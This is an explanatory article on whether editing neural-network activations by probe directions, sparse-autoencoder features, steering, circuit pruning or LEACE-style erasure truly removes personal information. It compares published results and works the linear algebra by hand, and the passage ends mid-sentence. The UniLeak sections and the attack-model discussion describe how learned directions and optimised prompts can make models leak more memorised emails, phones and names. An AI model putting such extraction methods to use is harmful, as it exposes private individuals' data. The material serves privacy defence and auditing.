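# Testing whether ablating learned directions removes personal information from neural network activations

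## What an identifier in an activation is, and what removing it could mean

Neural networks that process text, speech or images handle a lot of personal data. A language model may receive an email address in a prompt, reproduce a phone number that appeared in its training text, or reveal something about a writer that the writer never stated. Machine learning papers call such data personally identifiable information, or PII. An identifier is information that picks out one person, such as a name, an email address or a voice. Some privacy methods filter what goes into a model or what comes out of it. In others, researchers look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that goes along with the identifier, and cancel that pattern while the network runs.

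In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to two language models they had fine-tuned on the Enron corpus, a public collection of real company emails. Prompts designed to extract email addresses succeeded 5.15% of the time before the edit and 0.0% of the time after it at the strongest settings. This result covers only the models' output, so it doesn't show whether the addresses were also removed from the activations or from the models altogether. The answer to that depends on what counts as removal.

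### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers learned during training) and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for an input is called an activation. Most work on removing identifiers concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for each token at each layer. An email address usually takes up several tokens.

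Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the inside of a transformer in terms of a residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. For each token the stream starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. After layer ℓ it is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

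The residual stream makes personal information harder to remove. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, and attention copies information from one token's stream into another's. By the middle of the network, an address near the start of a prompt may have left traces many tokens later. Editing one token's stream at one layer does not remove the copies that attention has already made, or prevent a later layer from adding the same information again.

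### Directions, probes and features

An activation h with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector v of length one in that space. Multiplying the matching entries of v and h and adding up the products gives the component of h along v, written v·h.

Most of the methods assume that a concept such as "this text contains an email address" corresponds to one direction, and that a larger component along that direction means more of the concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals. They judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. They also describe the superposition hypothesis, that networks encode more concepts than an activation has dimensions. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular,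 and an edit along one disturbs others. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models tailor answers to cues about a user's race, age or gender, gives an example. In one test, ablating the race direction lowered the score for race-related content by 0.130, but also lowered the score for age-related content by 0.104.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They run labelled texts through the network, record the activations at one layer and fit the classifier to the labels. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, so its weights form a direction. Frikha and colleagues trained a probe for every layer on 41,952 text sequences, half of which contained an email address. They then intervened at the layer where the probe was most accurate.

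A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into parts without using labels. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that feature's own vector and adds the results to approximate h. *PrivacyScalpel* used an SAE with 65,536 features. Ideally each feature matches one concept that a person could name, but the SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features, so the match isn't guaranteed.

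### Where an identifier resides, and whether it is a type or a value

An identifier can come from three places, and an edit that deals with one of them may do nothing about the others.

In the simplest case, the activations carry an identifier because it is in the input, such as an address in a prompt or a voice in a recording. Editing the activations helps only against someone who can see them, or what the network computes from them, but not the input.

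An identifier may instead be stored in the model's weights, because the model memorised it during training. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. Memorisation is discoverable if the model produces the identifier when given the exact text that preceded it in the training data. It is extractable if an attacker without access to that data can construct a prompt that does the same, which is the more practical danger. Frikha and colleagues tested extraction by combining 3,300 names with four templates, such as "The email address of [NAME] is". Such a prompt doesn't include the address, so no activation need contain it until the model retrieves it from the weights.

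The hardest case is information that the model can infer from style or context. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a person whose records a developer has left out of training entirely. The training data still cover similar people, so when a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model generalises to an output that reveals the person's health status, even though there was no stored record to remove. Race, age or health alone seldom identifies one person, but several such attributes together can. Some disclosure of this kind is also unavoidable if a representation is to be useful. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of removing attributes from shared embeddings, cites the observation that a useful representation must reveal whatever the answer to its permitted task reveals.

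In all three cases, an identifier's type is distinct from its value. The type is the kind of identifier, such as "email address", and the value is the particular address that belongs to one person. The probe in *PrivacyScalpel* predicts whether a text contains an email address, so its direction concerns the type. High accuracy is not evidence that anyone could tell from the activation whose address it is. The directions of Marchyok and colleagues also concern the type, because their training labels mark only the class of each item. When they varied how many of the training examples were genuine memorised records, they found no consistent effect on extraction. They infer that the directions are shared across records and not tied to the memorised ones.

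Removing a type direction may stop a model from starting to write any email address, including ones it should write, yet leave a given person's address recoverable by other means. Research on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget data, has a similar confusion. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples ("untraining") from removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent ("unlearning").

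### The arithmetic of removal

The basic edit is projection. For a unit vector v, it replaces h with

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along v, and projection sends it to (0.8, −0.6), the same point as (2, 1). Nobody who sees only the edited activation can tell which of the two it came from. The activation (3, 1) ends up at (1.44, −1.08) and remains distinguishable from both. Projection removes differences along v and leaves all other differences unchanged. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, projecting out one direction leaves 4,095 dimensions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) learned directions from classifiers and projected them out. It found that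 one projection does not suffice, because a new classifier can often still recover the property, so it repeated the procedure many times.

Three other edits resemble projection, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Mean ablation sets the component along v to its average m over many inputs, so that h′ = h − (v·h − m)v. The result differs from projection by the same shift, mv, for every input, so it removes exactly the same information. But it gives later layers a value closer to what they normally get. *LEACE* (2023), which computes an erasing edit directly from the statistics of the data, also subtracts only the deviation from the mean, but its projection is not generally orthogonal.

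Zeroing an SAE feature subtracts the feature's value times its decoder vector. That value comes from the encoder and need not equal the component of h along the decoder vector, so part of the component usually remains. The result also depends on the implementation. Frikha and colleagues replaced the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, edited the activation directly and so kept that remainder. They added −2 times the feature's contribution, which reverses its sign instead of cancelling it as a factor of −1 would.

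Steering adds or subtracts a fixed vector. If v = (0.6, 0.8), subtracting 3v from (2, 1) and (5, 5) gives (0.2, −1.4) and (3.2, 2.6), which are exactly as far apart as before. An attacker who retrains a classifier on the shifted activations therefore loses no accuracy. Steering can still change what the model writes, because the later layers have not adapted to the shift. Marchyok and colleagues describe their defence as "projecting out" the directions, but the operation they specify is steering, because it subtracts a learned vector.

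| Edit of h = (2, 1) | Result | Component along v afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 for every input |
| Mean ablation, with an average of 0.5 | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 for every input |
| Zeroing an SAE feature with value 1.2 and decoder vector v | (1.28, 0.04) | 0.8 here, generally different for other inputs |
| Steering by −3v | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 here, different for other inputs |

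### How researchers find a direction

All of this requires a direction v. The simplest method for finding one, the difference in means, subtracts the average activation of texts without the identifier type from the average for texts that contain it, then scales the result to length one. Another method uses the weights of a trained linear probe.

Marchyok and colleagues found that the difference in means worked poorly for PII. Models rarely produce PII, and even when they do, it is typically not their most likely output, so the averages mostly reflect other things. The researchers instead had the model generate 200,000 texts and marked the PII in them with pattern matching and an automatic name tagger. They then used gradient optimisation, starting from random vectors, to find vectors that made the marked tokens more likely when added to the first token's residual stream.

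With an SAE, the direction is a feature's decoder vector, and the researcher has to choose the feature. Frikha and colleagues ranked features by how strongly they responded to known email addresses. Lee and colleagues started with a set of strongly responding features and chose the one whose suppression most lowered the probability of the correct PII.

These methods optimise different things, so they may not produce the same vector. Probe weights are fitted to separate labelled texts, while a steering vector is optimised to change the output. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point to cases in which a linear probe is highly accurate but steering along its direction does not reliably change behaviour. Even when steering along v changes the output, researchers need to compare the effect with that of matched steering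 along other directions before calling v the direction of the identifier.

### From decodable to deleted

Papers on this subject make claims of very different strength, often in similar words. It helps to set them out as a ladder:

1. Decodability: a probe can predict the identifier from the activation better than by guessing.
2. Use: the model's behaviour depends on that information in the activation.
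3. Suppression: the model produces the identifier less often.
4. Erasure: no attacker in a stated class can predict the identifier from the edited activation.
5. Deletion: nobody can obtain the identifier from the system at all, weights included.

Evidence for one rung does not establish the next. A model may not use an identifier that can be decoded from its activations, since an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to argue that a correlation between activations and a property cannot support a claim about what changing the activations would do.

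Even if the model uses a piece of information at one layer, removing it there may not change the output, because the model may also hold a copy elsewhere. For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after an ablation does not prove the information irrelevant. Ablation studies commonly assume that the edit removed all of the concept's content, and *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions openly.

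The gap between suppression and erasure is the one most often overlooked in privacy claims. Steering in two dimensions shows that an edit can change the output while preserving every difference between activations. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) found the same pattern at scale in *Suppression or Deletion*. For most of the 12 image-classifier unlearning methods they examined, they could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information because it was still present in the intermediate layers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, likewise lists interventions on hidden states among the methods that aim at suppression.

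Erasing an identifier from activations does not delete it from the model, because the edit leaves the weights unchanged and anyone who holds the model can switch the edit off. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) offers a strict test for the weights. If a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, unlearning has removed that fact only when the resulting weights would not have been predictably different had the true answer been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the answer must be zero, so knowing the weights does not help in guessing the answer. Editing activations cannot meet this test for a memorised address.

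Achieving a stronger form of removal does not automatically achieve the weaker ones. Retraining a model without a person's phone number is the standard way to remove the number from the weights, yet Bogen and colleagues point out that the retrained model may still generate it from what it has learned about other numbers. It is safer to infer from erasure that the model cannot use a concept. According to *LEACE*, this follows if no classifier in a family can predict the concept better than a constant guess, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model.

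Researchers hold four views on how far removing an identifier must go. The first is that an identifier is gone when the model stops producing it. The second requires that no linear classifier can find it in the edited activations, a condition known as linear guardedness. The third requires that an attacker cannot find it by training a new classifier of any kind on those activations. The fourth requires removing personal data from the weights or the training data, which is how machine learning researchers often read the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR.

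## The view that removal means the model stops producing the identifier

Most researchers who edit activations to protect personal data judge the edit by what the model writes afterwards. They count the real identifiers in its answers to prompts before and after the edit. If the count drops to zero and the model still works, they treat the identifiers as gone.

There is a good case for this view, because a person is harmed when a stranger reads their phone number, and a stranger who uses a chatbot reads only its text. Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) assume this kind of attacker in *PATCH*, one who can send prompts and read the replies but cannot look inside the model. Information that remains in the activations matters to that attacker only if it reaches the text. The model may also need the information for legitimate work. It cannot redact email addresses from a document, or copy one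 out of a letter when a user asks, unless its activations encode where they are.

Cost also matters because developers often discover a leak after training, when retraining from scratch without the leaked data would be expensive. Editing the activations takes little time, and the developer can check the effect on the output immediately.

### Zeroing neurons

Early versions of the approach edited single neurons. A neuron is one entry in the vector of hidden activations in an MLP, so setting it to zero ablates one coordinate axis. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the Enron emails and picked 20 phone numbers that it had memorised. They raised each neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured how sensitive the probability of the private tokens was to the neuron at each step, and summed these measurements to give the neuron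 a score. Then they set the 200 highest-scoring neurons to zero, about 0.5% of the total.

They measured the result with a quantity called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the real one)

The rank is the real number's place when the model orders all possible numbers from most to least likely. Each one-point drop in exposure puts the real number twice as far down the list. DEPN lowered average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which puts a typical number about 60 times further down. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.11.

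The comparison method was differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can affect the model much. It reduced exposure to 3.12 but raised perplexity to 5.43. A BERT model that had never seen the Enron emails had an exposure of 1.58. Measured by exposure, the edited model still contained a good deal of information about the numbers.

The effect of the edit also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With "Contact me at", the words that preceded the numbers in the training text, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77. With "You can call me at", it fell only from 13.04 to 12.84. Wu and colleagues present these results as evidence of robustness because exposure fell for all six wordings they tried, but it fell by less than half a point for the three that did not begin with "Contact me". When they tried to protect 1,000 records at once, zeroing 2,000 neurons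 lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03.

The choice of neurons may also matter less than the method assumes. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered exposure from 15.54 to 12.48, more than half the reduction from zeroing the selected ones.

An edit that protects some people can expose others. The same group reported this a year later as the "privacy seesaw" in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024). They applied DEPN to GPT-2 to protect 22 phone numbers. Exposure fell for 20 and did not change for the other two, but it rose for 977 of the 27,357 numbers that the model had not memorised. These numbers started from a much lower risk, and the count does not separate large rises from trivial ones. Still, an evaluation that covers only the protected records would miss the effect.

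Their remedy, APNEAP, replaces zeroing with steering. It computes the average difference between activations for private texts and for copies with the private details blanked out, and uses this difference to shift the selected neurons. It also adds synthetic private records, written by GPT-4, to the data used to find the neurons. For the 93 phone numbers GPT-2 had memorised, APNEAP reduced exposure from 16.13 to 9.23, compared with 11.85 for DEPN, and raised perplexity less. Retraining without any private data gave 3.44. Steering more than 3,500 neurons reduced exposure to 1.39 but raised perplexity somewhat. The steering vector itself may contribute little, since random noise on the selected neurons worked about as well in *SEA privacy (2025)*, a student project.

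### PrivacyScalpel step by step

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so zeroing it can damage abilities that have nothing to do with privacy. Frikha and colleagues designed *PrivacyScalpel* to avoid this by editing SAE features instead. The results below are for Gemma2-2b, the smaller of their two fine-tuned models.

The researchers first chose a layer. Their probes for texts containing an email address did best at layer 9, with 94.7% accuracy, but every layer scored above 91%. The layer 5 probe classified about 16 fewer of the roughly 8,400 held-out texts correctly, so the probe results give little reason to prefer one middle layer to another. Even the first layer reached 92.9%, probably because an email address is easy to recognise from its characters.

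In a second, more informative check, the researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them, without editing any feature. With the replacement at layer 9, the model leaked as often as before, on 5.15% of prompts, but at layer 20 the leakage fell to 3.27%. Frikha and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that information about PII is less prominent in later layers. The drop also shows that reconstruction error alone can suppress more than a third of the leakage, so a reduction after an SAE edit may not come from the features the researchers chose.

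The SAE allowed 512 of its 65,536 features to be active on any one token. To rank the features, the researchers ran 1,538 Enron texts through the model and recorded the feature values from the start of each address onwards. This ranking favors features that respond strongly, even those that respond strongly to all text.

They then tried two kinds of edit:

- **Ablation** set the top-ranked features to zero.
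- **Steering** subtracted a multiple of a fixed vector from the active features. The vector came from a probe trained on all features, from a probe trained on the top-ranked ones, or from the difference in means.

To limit the damage, both edits changed only the newest token's activations at each step of generation and left those of earlier prompt tokens unchanged.

They combined 3,300 names with four templates to make 13,200 test prompts, and measured the extraction rate, the share of prompts to which the model responds with the correct address. They removed the test addresses from the data used to develop the edit, so the result does not depend on having developed the edit with those addresses.

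Before the edit, about 680 of the prompts led the model to produce the correct address. Ablating 100 features lowered the share of prompts that did so only to 3.72%, ablating 1,000 lowered it to 0.03%, and ablating 2,000 lowered it to 0.01%, which is a single prompt. Utility, the average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, fell from 58.52 to 58.05. The strongest steering along either probe vector removed all the measured leaks.

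Frikha and colleagues argue that the SAE made this possible. When they zeroed 2,000 entries of the activation directly, without an SAE, leakage also reached 0.01% but utility fell to 55.40. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the edits differ greatly in size. Gemma2-2b's activations have 2,304 entries per token, a figure the paper does not mention, so the edit without the SAE zeroed 87% of the layer, while the edit with the SAE removed 3% of the features. Zeroing 87% of the layer lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, which suggests that the multiple-choice questions are a weak test of the damage.

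A fairer comparison is between edits that leave the model equally useful. Zeroing 1,000 entries without the SAE left utility at 58.07, almost the same as ablating 2,000 features with it, but leakage was 2.83% without the SAE and 0.01% with it. The SAE therefore helps with ablation, but not with every edit. At medium strength, steering by the difference in means eliminated the leaks with or without the SAE, and utility was higher without it (57.25 against 56.60).

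None of this shows that the chosen features encode email addresses in particular. When Lee and colleagues compared SAE edits with random edits of equal size, only 1 of 36 configurations met all their criteria.

### One direction per identifier type

*PrivacyScalpel* needs known email addresses to rank its features. Marchyok and colleagues avoid this in their system, UniLeak, by learning directions from text that the model generates itself. They learn separate sets of directions for email addresses, phone numbers and personal names, with one vector per layer in each set.

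The researchers tested these directions on three models, each fine-tuned on the Enron emails and on TREC, a collection of mailing-list messages from the World Wide Web Consortium. They had each model generate 200,000 texts and counted the distinct identifiers that also appeared in its training data. They did this with two existing prompting methods, one that starts from an empty prompt and one that uses single-token prompts optimised to draw out PII.

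Adding the directions increased the count in 15 of 18 cases with empty prompts and in 12 of 18 with optimised ones. The increases varied widely. With empty prompts, the count rose from 28,431 to 35,741 for names in Phi-2 trained on Enron, but only from 716 to 729 for email addresses in GPT-Neo trained on TREC. Someone able to alter a model's internals could therefore use such directions to make it leak more, and an auditor could use them to look for leaks that ordinary prompts miss.

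As a defence, Marchyok and colleagues subtracted the directions instead. They tested this only on the smallest of the three models, the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. The table shows how many distinct training identifiers were extracted before and after subtraction.

| Identifier type | TREC, empty prompt | Enron, empty prompt | TREC, optimised prompts | Enron, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
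| Email addresses | 716 → 677 | 2,428 → 2,174 | 741 → 627 | 2,363 → 0 |
| Phone numbers | 135 → 124 | 1,957 → 1,767 | 137 → 45 | 2,040 → 0 |
| Personal names | 4,017 → 3,090 | 21,651 → 18,089 | 4,399 → 1,951 | 21,884 → 366 |

In the last column, the model leaked no email addresses or phone numbers because its text had degenerated into gibberish. Marchyok and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude the column from their summary. They report a 1.08- to 5-fold reduction for the other nine results, but the counts in their table give between 1.06-fold and 3-fold. With empty prompts, subtraction was a modest defence, removing between 5% and 23% of the leaks.

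Differential privacy reduced leakage far more. After fine-tuning with it, the same model produced 91 Enron email addresses from empty prompts instead of 2,428. Marchyok and colleagues chose not to rely on it because it harms text quality.

In their comparison of attacks, each extraction method recovered between 1% and 13% of identifiers that no other method found. For Enron email addresses in Phi-2, optimised prompts combined with the learned directions produced more than 1,400 addresses that the other methods missed. A count from any one attack is therefore a lower bound on what the model can leak. An edit that brings that count to zero has stopped that attack, but others may still succeed.

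### Editing circuits

PATCH, a method by Hughes and colleagues, looks for the circuits that produce PII and cuts some of their connections, instead of editing features or directions. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections that carry information between them to produce a given behaviour.

The researchers fine-tuned six small models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which contain names, locations and references to race or nationality. For each of these types, they took 1,000 passages and copied each one, replacing the identifier with another of the same type, such as "Berlin" with "New York". A method called edge attribution patching scores each connection by how much it contributes to the difference in the model's predictions between the two versions. PATCH selects the highest-scoring 5% or 1% of connections for each type, finds those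 that all three types share, and sets them to zero or to their average.

PATCH edits only shared connections, so it does not target names or locations separately. In GPT2-Large, the circuits for names and locations shared 70% of their components but only 30% of their connections. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the seesaw effect in earlier work, because changing a whole component to protect one type of personal information disturbs the other types that pass through it.

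To attack each model they generated 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, three times over, and ignored any PII that the model could already produce before fine-tuning. They report two measures. If G is the set of identifiers in the model's output and T is the set in the training data, then

precision = |G ∩ T| / |G|  and  recall = |G ∩ T| / |T|

Recall is the share of identifiers in the training data that leaked. Precision is the share of identifiers in the output that are real, so the higher it is, the more an attacker can trust what the model writes.

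They compared PATCH with APNEAP, scrubbing and differential privacy. The guarantee of differential privacy has a strength, ε. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, which is a weak promise on paper, though the method often protects better in practice than the bound requires. These are the results for GPT2-Large:

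| Defence | Perplexity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.14 | 40.0% | 10.9% |
| APNEAP | within 1 point of no defence | 26.0% | 7.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 12.00 | 42.1% | 5.4% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 14.97 | 15.3% | 2.0% |
| PATCH | within 1 point of no defence | plotted without a figure | about 1.8% |
| PATCH with differential privacy, ε = 8 | reported as stable | about 80% | about 1% |

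PATCH matched the strictest differential privacy setting on recall, with a much smaller increase in perplexity. Hughes and colleagues report the reduction in recall across models inconsistently, as up to 65% in their abstract and 80–86% in their results. The GPT2-Large figures fit the higher range.

The most worrying result is in the last row, where adding PATCH to a model trained with differential privacy cut recall to about 1% but doubled precision. The model rarely produced real names, but about four in five of the names it did produce were real, compared with four in ten in the undefended model. An attacker can't check which names are real, so the higher precision gives them more reason to trust each one. Judged by recall alone, this would be the best defence in the table, a reading Hughes and colleagues rightly warn against. They add that the differential privacy guarantee does not cover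 PATCH's search for circuits in the private training data, so anyone who needs the formal guarantee should search in separate data.

Scrubbing removes PII from the training text before the model sees it. It depends on an automatic tagger, and the one Hughes and colleagues used is about 86% accurate, so some PII gets through. They plot their scrubbing results without giving numbers, but *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for a small GPT-Neo model trained on the same court cases. Scrubbing lowered the model's accuracy at predicting PII from 31.9% to 19.5%, and switching off selected neurons lowered it to 18.1%. Accuracy on other text fell from 59.1% to 37.7% with scrubbing, but only to 50.2% with the neuron edit. The likelihood of extraction was lower with scrubbing (0.27%) than with the neuron edit (0.83%). Which defence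 is better depends on the measure and on how much damage to the model the developer will accept.

### What these tests left out

In all of these evaluations, the tested prompts produced fewer real identifiers after the edit. This result is useful, but the evaluations covered a narrow range of attacks.

*PrivacyScalpel* used only prompts that supply a person's name. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such prompts from ones that repeat the text before the identifier in the training data. It cites earlier work in which the copied prompts extracted more and longer copies worked better. Two of the four *PrivacyScalpel* templates imitate the header of a forwarded email, which is closer to the training text than a plain question, but they are still templates rather than copied text. An attacker who has an old email thread could use its actual text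 as the prompt.

Hughes and colleagues used no targeted prompts. Their recall figures also depend on how much text they generated, since generating more can raise recall but can't lower it. They generated 10,000 texts per run, while Marchyok and colleagues generated 200,000.

The attacker did not adapt to the defence in any of the main tests. The prompts for *PrivacyScalpel* were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for new ones that worked on the edited model. The extraction tests counted an identifier only if the model wrote it out exactly, so an address spelled in words, or a phone number with one wrong digit, would count as protected. Even zero leaks in 13,200 prompts is compatible with a small positive leakage rate.

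The tests of usefulness also missed something. They measured perplexity or accuracy on general questions, which would not show whether the edited model can still write an email address when it should, such as when a user asks it to draft a contact page. An edit that made the model unable to write any address could still get a perfect score.

### When controlling the output is enough

Someone who holds this view can reply that most of these gaps call for better output tests rather than a different definition of removal. If a company runs a model on its own servers, keeps the weights and activations private, and returns only text, then an identifier that never appears in the text never reaches an outsider. Requiring that the identifier also be unrecoverable from the activations would be pointless in this case, because no outsider can obtain them.

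The reply is sound for that arrangement, but it makes the claim depend entirely on the output test, and the DEPN results show why this is risky. The edit worked for the wording used in the training text but hardly at all for "You can call me at", so a small change in the prompt brought most of the information back. Information left in the activations therefore matters even to a developer who cares only about the output text, because an untested prompt might draw it out.

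If only the text matters, a developer could leave the activations alone and run a filter that blocks anything shaped like an email address. Wu and colleagues dismiss this kind of filter in *DEPN* because it does not address the underlying issue, but that objection assumes that something besides the output matters. On the output view, an activation edit is worth using only if it catches what a filter misses, such as names or unusual spellings, or does less damage. None of the evaluations of DEPN, APNEAP, *PrivacyScalpel*, UniLeak or PATCH includes a plain output filter as a baseline.

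The reply fails when other people can access the model's internals. Anyone can download the original versions of the models in these studies, and if a developer released a fine-tuned version, recipients would have its weights too and could switch the edit off. Marchyok and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model's parameters when they measure how much their directions increase leakage. Other systems keep the weights private but share activations, for instance by storing them in a shared database or sending them from a phone to a server. Steering gives little protection there because it preserves every difference between activations. People who receive the activations can train a classifier on them without making the model write anything.

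## The view that removal means no linear classifier can find the identifier

Testing an edit by training classifiers on the activations has the same problem as testing it with prompts, because a new classifier may find the identifier even if all earlier ones failed. Some researchers therefore limit the attacker to linear classifiers, for which a proof can cover every possible set of weights.

Linear classifiers are a good place to start. Each attention head and MLP in a transformer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a weight matrix, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. Most researchers also use linear probes to show that an activation contains a piece of information. A stronger guarantee may not be achievable. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can stop every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful content, unless they know in detail how the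 data arose. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested a modest extension, quadratic erasure, and found that every version backfired, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn.

### Training a probe, projecting it out and repeating

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues called their procedure iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Each round trains a linear classifier on the activations left by the previous round, then projects out the direction of the classifier's weights. The procedure stops when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. The directions are perpendicular to one another, so a later round doesn't undo an earlier one.

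One test of INLP used embeddings of the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly before INLP was applied. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3%, no better than chance, after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left accuracy at 80.7%.

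A small example shows why one round usually isn't enough. Suppose that activations have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and that half of the texts are by Ann and half by Ben. The average activation is (1, 0) for Ann's texts and (−1, 0) for Ben's. Over all the texts, x₁ has variance 3, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, which gives the covariance matrix

Σ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]

A probe fitted by least squares has weights proportional to (1, −1). x₂ has the same average for both authors, but it shares some of its noise with x₁, so subtracting x₂ makes the prediction more accurate. Projecting out the probe's direction turns (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2). Ann's average is now (0.5, 0.5) and Ben's is (−0.5, −0.5), so a new probe can still distinguish the authors. A second round removes the only direction left, and every text ends up at (0, 0).

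Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed projecting out the difference between the two class means instead. In the example that difference is (2, 0), so the edit gives (0, x₂) and both authors have the average (0, 0). In their experiments on gender in word embeddings, one round of this mean projection reduced linear classifiers to almost the same accuracy as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. They attribute INLP's extra rounds to the classifier it used, a support vector machine, whose weights depend mostly on the examples near the boundary between the classes rather than those further inside.

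INLP's extra rounds also raised the embeddings' agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. The gain had little to do with removing gender, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement when they added random projections after the mean projection.

Marchyok and colleagues found that the difference in means was a poor direction for changing how often a model writes PII, but it is the direction that must be removed to hide a label from linear classifiers.

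### Why equal class means are enough

A linear predictor turns an activation h into scores b + Wh, one for each class, and a loss function penalises scores that fit the true class z badly. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several sets of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are both convex. Activations linearly guard z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that gives the same scores to every activation.

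The *LEACE* paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. One half of the proof takes four steps:

1. Take any linear predictor and consider the activations of one class. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average loss for the class is therefore at least the loss at the class's average score.
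2. Since the predictor is linear, the class's average score is the score of its mean activation.
3. If all classes have the same mean activation μ, this score is b + Wμ for every class.
4. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least that of a predictor that ignores the activation and always outputs b + Wμ. That is a constant guess, so it can't beat the best constant guess.

In symbols, with μ_z for the mean of class z,

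E[L(b + Wh, z)] ≥ E[L(b + Wμ_z, z)] = E[L(b + Wμ, z)] ≥ min over constants c of E[L(c, z)]

Conversely, if the class means differ, some linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant guess. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess gives class 1 a probability equal to its frequency p. When the weights are zero and the predictor makes this guess, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is p(μ − μ₁), where μ is the overall mean and μ₁ is the mean of class 1. If the class means differ, μ₁ differs from μ, so the gradient is not zero and a small change in the weights can lower the loss.

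A third way to state the condition uses covariance. Let z_j be 1 for examples of class j and 0 for all others. Then

Cov(h_i, z_j) = P(class j) × (mean of h_i in class j − overall mean of h_i)

The class means are equal exactly when every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every class label. An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix P and adds a constant also multiplies these covariances by P, so it guards the label if and only if P sends the differences between class means to zero. Mean projection meets this condition, but projecting out a probe's weights does not whenever the weights point in a different direction from the difference in means, as (1, −1) does in the example.

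### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

Many edits pass the test, including one that replaces every activation with zero. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between the original and the edited version. For two classes with difference in means δ, overall mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it works as follows:

1. Whiten the activations by computing y = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ). Every direction now has variance 1, and components along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
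2. Project out Σ^(−1/2)δ, which is the difference in means in the new coordinates.
3. Unwhiten by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), then add μ back.

Together, the three steps amount to

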